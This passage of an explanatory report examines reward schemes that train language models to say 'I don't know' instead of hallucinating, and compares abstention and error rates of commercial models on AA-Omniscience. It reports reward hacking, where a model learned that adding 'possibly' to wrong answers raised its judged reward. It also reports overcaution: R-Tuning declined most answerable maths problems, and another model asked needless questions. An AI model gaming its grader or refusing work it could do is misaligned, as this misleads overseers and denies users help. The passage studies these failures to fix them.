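Reflection therefore first taught the model to decline through supervised training on examples, 66% of them abstentions and the rest correct answers. Whether "I don't know" is honest depends on what a particular model knows, so the examples had to come from Beam itself. Reflection sampled an earlier version of Beam, which already had some abstention training, 16 times per question at six levels of reasoning effort. It took abstentions from questions where the model mostly declined and otherwise answered wrongly, and correct answers from questions where it mostly answered correctly and otherwise declined.

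Sampling at six levels may have mattered later because it gave the model examples of long reasoning that ends in "I don't know", which an outcome reward would never have favoured.

For the reinforcement learning, Reflection again sampled 16 responses per question and dropped every question whose responses all earned the same reward, since those provide no training signal for GRPO. It sorted the remaining questions into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. In the low bands, at least one response to each question had to be an abstention, so the model always had a better alternative to guessing.

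A language model then judged each final answer against a reference answer that Reflection had verified by search. A right answer received a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

In the earlier example of eight responses about a date the model never learned, the average reward is now 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.35.

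| Response | Number | Advantage with outcome reward | Advantage with Beam's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by luck | 1 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.38 | −0.90 |

Training now rewards "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. The lucky guess still gets the highest reward, as does any invented CV that came before it, but the five guesses average −0.32, so the model no longer gains by guessing at such dates.

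### Why Reflection dropped a finer reward

Reflection first used a five-level reward. A confident right answer ranked highest, followed by a hedged right answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Like the Brier penalty in RLCR, this scheme should punish confident errors most.

But RLCR makes the model state its confidence as a number and scores it with a fixed formula, whereas Reflection's judge had to infer confidence from the wording. The model trained with that judge learned to exploit this weakness. When a judge ranks answers this way, adding "possibly" to a wrong answer raises its reward without making the model more careful.

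Reflection reduced the reward to three levels and told the judge to penalize empty responses and responses with several answers. Hedged answers now count as abstentions, so "possibly 2005" earns 0.5 whether or not 2005 is right. The company wanted to keep the model from refusing outright in other tasks, where a tentative answer can be useful. As a result, some of the counted abstentions may still contain a wrong, though hedged, date.

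### Fewer abstentions lost at high effort

Like Zhao and colleagues, Reflection found that higher reasoning effort made its model commit to wrong answers more often. Before the reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. Afterwards, the share was 12%.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training can counter what happened in the Mylopoulos example, where gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low effort but answered 2005 at high effort. The test was probably small, since Reflection's breakdown of its held-out questions covers only 117. But even if each percentage came from 50 questions, chance would be unlikely to produce such a large drop.

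However, the two percentages cover different sets of questions, because the trained model declines more at low effort. If it declined 20 of 100 questions before training and 60 afterwards, about eight of the 20 abstentions would turn into errors at high effort, compared with about seven of the 60. The training would still have helped, because most of the 40 newly declined questions would stay declined at high effort, but this would be more a general increase in caution than a specific resistance to long reasoning. Counts of questions at each level of effort would distinguish the two.

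A model can reduce its errors by declining to answer anything, so its accuracy on questions it knows matters too. Reflection grouped the 117 questions by how often Beam had answered them correctly before the reinforcement learning. Beam's accuracy on the questions it knew stayed roughly stable, while confident errors became rarer and abstentions more common. A general reluctance to answer would have lowered accuracy on the known questions.

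During training, Reflection also tracked accuracy and hallucination on 600 questions from AA-Omniscience, calculating the hallucination rate as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. An outside judge graded these answers, which is a useful safeguard after the trouble with Reflection's own judge.

For the finished model, Reflection's benchmark table lists only the AA-Omniscience index, which Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, calculates by adding a point for a right answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer and counting an abstention as zero. Beam scored 10.8 on the public questions. That could mean 30% right, 19% wrong and 51% declined, or 50% right, 39% wrong and 11% declined. Reflection itself warns that a single index can hide this difference. (The score is for version 1 of the benchmark. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become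 too easy, and most models score lower on it, according to Artificial Analysis.)

In a separate comparison, the version of Beam specialized in coding and mathematics scored 0.2 on the index, and the version with abstention training scored 10.7. The final model, which learned from both, scored 11.3, so it kept the benefit. But the two specialized versions differ in much more than abstention training, so that training does not account for the whole gap between them.

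Reflection states that the training changes when the model answers, not what it knows, so it reduces wrong answers but doesn't add right ones. For the Mylopoulos question, the best the training could do is make the model say "I don't know" at high effort too.

### When is a refusal needless?

Wei and colleagues used almost the same method on much smaller models. Their reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Beam's reward values are different, but both sets give the same advantages because GRPO uses only how rewards compare within a group. The researchers trained on one benchmark, CRAG, and tested on four, with and without documents that might contain the answer.

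| Llama-3.1-8B, average of four benchmarks | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents, outcome reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No documents, abstention reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents, outcome reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents, abstention reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

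Without documents, the abstention reward left the share of correct answers almost unchanged and turned most of the wrong answers into abstentions, which agrees with Reflection's account. With documents, the share of correct answers also rose, presumably because the model learned to use the documents better.

Compared with the outcome reward, however, the abstention reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, which means the model declined some questions it would have answered correctly. To see how this depends on the reward, Wei and colleagues also trained versions that lost or gained half a point for declining. The next table gives the results on CRAG with documents, along with the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining.

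| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of +0.5 for abstaining encourages too much abstention. But they compare the versions by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which suits a model that should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1, so about 63% of the additional abstentions replaced a right answer. A model that should answer only when it is at least 75% sure ought to withhold answers this likely to be wrong. At that threshold, a wrong answer should lose three points, and the version with +0.5 would then score about +3 points per 100 questions and the one with 0 about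 −2. The better version therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be, which differs between medicine and a quiz.

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, makes the penalty for wrong answers adjustable. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ, so answering has a higher expected score than declining when the probability of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% with λ = 1, as for Beam, and 91% with λ = 10. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty on hard problems from the MATH benchmark. The model trained without a penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong. With λ = 1, the model got 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right, about one percentage point fewer right than without a penalty. With λ = 10, it got only 2.75% wrong, but it declined 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right.

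A single model that adjusts to the penalty would be more practical than a separate copy for each use. When Mohamadi and colleagues stated a varying penalty in the prompt during training, abstention rose with the penalty, but only by 8 points across a range where the separate models differed by 34. A model trained with the penalty fixed at its average did slightly better. Wu and colleagues' first attempt with varying thresholds failed in a similar way.

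Beam's reward has the 50% threshold built in, so the training encourages the model to answer even when it is only 51% sure. Someone who needs answers that are 90% certain therefore can't rely on its decision to answer. A cut-off on stated confidence avoids this problem because the user can set it after training. On MATH, though, Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than a model trained in the style of RLCR whenever errors carried a penalty.

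In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce needless refusals without changing the threshold. They gave Llama-3-8B questions with accompanying documents, then sampled more answers to the questions it had declined. Its answers to many of these were mostly wrong, but its answers to some were nearly always right. Under a fixed reward, the model gets the same reward for declining either kind of question.

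CalibraRL therefore ties the reward for declining to the other responses in the group. It uses the number of right and wrong answers to estimate *q*, the probability that the model's true accuracy on this question is below 50%:

reward for declining = 0.5 × (2*q* − 1)

The estimate starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. In the example with one right answer and four wrong ones, *q* is 0.89, and the reward for declining is +0.39. With four right and one wrong, *q* is 0.11, and the reward is −0.39. If all responses decline, there is no evidence either way, so the reward is 0.

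The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus half the Brier penalty on the model's confidence. A wrong answer scores −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.13 at 50%. Zhang and colleagues report that CalibraRL gave more precise answers and fewer hallucinations than strong alternatives, and reduced calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

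They tested it only when documents were supplied. They measured confidence by the average probability of the words in the response. Damani and colleagues found a similar measure unreliable once a model had settled on an answer in its reasoning.

The way a model learns to decline also affects how often it declines questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, in which a model only imitates examples. They sampled 256 responses to every training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the answer to imitate. The resulting model declined 91.3% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and got 2.4% right. The version trained with the abstention reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model. Reinforcement learning penalizes a refusal when the model could have answered correctly, but imitation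 doesn't. Beam's training also began with imitation, but the reinforcement learning that followed could correct excessive caution.

### Giving up on hard questions

Damani and colleagues raise a different objection, that once a model learns to decline hard questions, it may stop attempting them during training and so never find the reasoning that would have solved them.

Their own experiment shows little sign of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the same values as Beam's, and then told it to answer every question. It got 62.1% right on HotpotQA, the same as with RLCR and about a percentage point less than with the outcome reward. But HotpotQA requires little exploration, so a loss of this kind might not appear there. The model's calibration error was much higher than with RLCR, at 0.31 against 0.03.

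Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles provide better evidence. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is lying from their statements. With λ = 20, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, ended up declining every puzzle. Its responses then all earned the same reward, so it had nothing to learn from and could not train its way out of declining.

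With λ = 10, the model nearly did the same. Early in training it declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but it still attempted enough of them to recover, and it later declined only about 10%. It kept declining more than 95% of the hard puzzles, which made up a third of the set. The same model trained without a penalty got 84% of all puzzles right, so it must have solved at least half of the hard ones. A 50% chance of being right doesn't justify answering when the threshold is 91%, but the model might have improved beyond 50% if it had kept trying.

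Beam's training largely avoids this risk. Its abstention reward applies only to short factual questions, where further attempts can't produce a fact the model never learned. The separate version for mathematics and coding did not receive this training and scored 97.3% on AIME 2026. The final model scored 96.9%, so it did not start refusing mathematics problems.

Behaviour learned in one task can still spread to others. In another part of Beam's training, the model practised asking users for missing information, then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection had to add penalties to stop this.

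A model that abstains can also be asked again. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the model trained with λ = 1 each Knights and Knaves puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it answered. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Retrying makes sense for a puzzle, where a new chain of thought may lead to the solution. For the Mylopoulos question, it would defeat the purpose of abstaining, because a model that is asked often enough will eventually name a year.

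### The reasoning behind an abstention

None of these rewards depends on how the model reasons before it declines to answer. If the Mylopoulos chain had kept its imaginary CV and its false claim about 2001 but ended in "I don't know", Beam's reward would have given it the same 0.5 as a short and honest chain.

The fall from 41% to 12% therefore has two possible explanations. The trained model may treat an early guess as one candidate and look for reasons to doubt it. Or it may defend the guess as before and learn only to decline at the end. Reflection did not test whether Beam's reasoning became less biased. It would help to plant the same wrong date early in Beam's chains before and after the training, and compare the text that follows as well as the final answer.

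Wei and colleagues also tried adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning to their three-level reward, but the three-level reward alone generally worked better.

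## How often current commercial models answer wrongly or decline

The leading commercial models are closed, and most show users at best a summary of their reasoning, so outsiders have to judge them mainly by their answers. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that Reflection used to track Beam, covers many of these models and distinguishes wrong answers from abstentions.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the benchmark, with 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis, each model gets one attempt per question and no search engine or other tools, so the results measure how much a model can recall and how often it declines when it can't.

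Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with a reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions the model being tested answered correctly. The net score, which the first version called the index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses not graded as correct. A partial answer counts the same as "I don't know" in both the net score and the hallucination rate.

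Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience came out in October 2026 with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions and the 600 it had published with the first version, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones at launch, so the published questions are a fair sample, at least until developers train on them.

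### Two ways to lead

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on version 1.1, and Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates. No OpenAI model is in the top three on any of these measures.

Artificial Analysis summarizes the leaders by accuracy, net score or hallucination rate, but the other shares can be calculated. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. For the Gemini models, only limits can be calculated. Neither has a net score above 64, the third-place score, and both give hardly any wrong answers, so their accuracy can't be much higher than 64%.

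| Model and reasoning effort | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partial | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 78% | about 13% | about 9% | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77% | about 13% | about 10% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | at most about 66% | about 1% to 4% | at least about a third | 4% |
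| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most about 66% | about 1% to 4% | at least about a third | 4% |

When Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining. The Gemini models almost always decline in that situation, but they answer fewer questions correctly.

Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable 5.2 scores higher on it. If three points were deducted instead, which suits a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure, Fable 5.2 would score about 43. Carbon would beat that if it got more than about half of the questions right.

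The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to quality, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%, though its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters.

Press reports have given Carbon's hallucination rate as 4.2%, which agrees with Artificial Analysis' rounded figure of 4% for medium effort. If Carbon got 60 of 100 questions right, this rate would mean fewer than two wrong answers among the other 40.

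Fable 5.2's results also carry the label "default fallback", meaning another Claude model may answer in its place. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to the first Claude Fable 5. Some of the errors and abstentions attributed to Fable may therefore come from a different model.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

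Two OpenAI models from the summer of 2026 had similar accuracy but very different hallucination rates. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on the first version of the benchmark, with both models at maximum effort. If each model got 60 of 100 questions right, GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 37 wrong answers and GPT-6 Astra about 20.

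Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's, so, as Artificial Analysis points out, its lower hallucination rate did not come at the expense of accuracy. But most of the improvement in hallucination rate came from answering less. If Sol got 60 of 100 questions right and 37 wrong, Astra would get 64 right and 18 wrong. Only about four of the 19 or so wrong answers that disappeared could have become right answers, so the rest must have become abstentions or partial answers. Other plausible values for Sol's accuracy give a similar split.

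Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction over the same summer. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain. If Opus 4.8 got half of the questions right, wrong answers would have risen from 18% to about 22% of all questions.

Claude Fable 5.1 also answered more questions than Fable 5, but its net score was no higher. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

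| First version of the benchmark | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43.4 |

The newer model gave 1.8 points more right answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones, so half of the net increase in answers was wrong.

From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, by contrast, the share of declined and partial answers stayed at about 9%, while right answers rose from 67% to 79% and wrong ones fell from 24% to 12%. The two models were tested on different question sets, so the comparison is rough, but the newer set is harder for most models. More frequent abstention also can't explain a rise in right answers. Fable 5.2 probably stores more of the relevant facts or retrieves them more reliably.

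A year earlier, when the benchmark was new, Artificial Analysis found that the leading models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. At the time, Anthropic led because its models hallucinated less, and OpenAI and xAI did well because theirs were more accurate. Anthropic now leads on accuracy.

### More effort, more answers?

Zhao and colleagues found that longer thinking often turned abstentions into wrong answers. Artificial Analysis tests some models at several levels of reasoning effort, so its current results allow a limited check of this finding.

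Fable 5.2 shows no sign of the problem between high and maximum effort. It answered about nine in ten questions at all three settings in the first table, and its accuracy rose by 2 points without more wrong answers. However, Zhao and colleagues saw their largest changes between low and high effort. Fable 5.2 also declined only about one in ten questions at high effort, so that number could not fall much further.

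Carbon may be different. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on AA-Omniscience at high effort when Google announced it in October, before Fable 5.2 came out. But its 4% hallucination rate is for medium effort. Carbon at high effort is not among the three lowest rates, the third of which is 8%. If the ranking by hallucination rate includes both settings, more effort at least roughly doubled Carbon's rate. That would fit the pattern Zhao and colleagues described, though higher accuracy could still have made the extra effort worthwhile.

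It isn't a general feature of Google's models, because Argon reached its 4% at high effort, the highest setting it has.

### What developers publish themselves

The hallucination rates that developers report for their models can be much lower than those from AA-Omniscience. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launch announcement and found that OpenAI had changed the model's rate from 4.2% to 2% within hours. OpenAI also lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

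The changes also affect the size of the claimed improvement. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol by the first figures, about a fifth as often by the second, and slightly more than half as often on AA-Omniscience.

Artificial Analysis measured 51% and 92% for the same two models, so OpenAI must have used a different measure, different questions or both. Astra does better than Sol in both sources, but a reader can't compare OpenAI's 2% with Gemini's 4%. OpenAI's original 4.2% for Astra is also unrelated to the 4.2% in the press reports about Carbon.

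Google DeepMind has the models with the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, but its benchmark table for Gemini 4 has no separate test of factual accuracy or abstention. The table covers coding, computer use, science, cybersecurity and other skills. It includes AA-Omniscience only as part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over nine benchmarks shown in the first row. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of that index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate.

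The index gives developers a reason to train models to abstain, which Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks fail to do. If Fable 5.2 replaced all its wrong answers with "I don't know", it would gain almost 3 points on the index. In Google's table, only 2 points separate the top three models, Carbon (59), Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and GPT-6 Astra (57).

However, the formula can slightly raise a model's score for withholding a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9. AA-Omniscience then contributes 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for the hallucination rate, or 10.04 in total. If the model also declined one of the questions it had got right, those figures would be 7.8 and 2.27, or 10.07 in total. This happens because a very accurate model leaves so few questions without a right answer that one more abstention noticeably lowers its hallucination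 rate. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since withholding a right answer always lowers it by a point.

### Answers from documents need a separate test

The closed-book figures don't predict how often people will see a false statement when they use these models with a search engine or give them documents to work from, as many do. In Zhao and colleagues' test, longer thinking reduced GPT-5 mini's errors when it had search and increased them when it didn't.

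Artificial Analysis has a separate test for work based on documents, its version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from the company Harvey. Models carry out 120 legal tasks in 24 areas of practice. Judges check the finished work against the documents for each task, and a single important hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero. This test requires a model to avoid contradicting or adding to facts it has been given, while AA-Omniscience requires it to recognize when it doesn't know a fact. A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

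### Why the rates fell

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis attributes part of Argon's progress over earlier Gemini models to fewer hallucinations. Google's page for Gemini 4 doesn't explain how the company made the models decline more often. Rewards for abstaining, examples of honest "I don't know" answers and a cut-off on the model's confidence could produce a low hallucination rate, separately or together.

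A new model also differs from its predecessor in other ways, such as size. Artificial Analysis suggested that xAI's Grok 4 owed its high accuracy in 2025 to its size (3 trillion parameters, according to Elon Musk), and expected Opus 5 to know fewer facts than the larger Fable 5. A larger model may give fewer wrong answers only because it has learned more. To find the effect of one intervention, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the intervention and one without, as Wei and colleagues did with their abstention reward.

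Early commitment is even harder to judge from the scores. Like Beam's reward, the benchmark's grading depends only on the answer, so an abstention counts the same whether the model defended an early guess or weighed several candidates. Telling these cases apart requires access to the full chain of thought, and preferably the ability to cut it short and force an early answer, as Google could with its own models.
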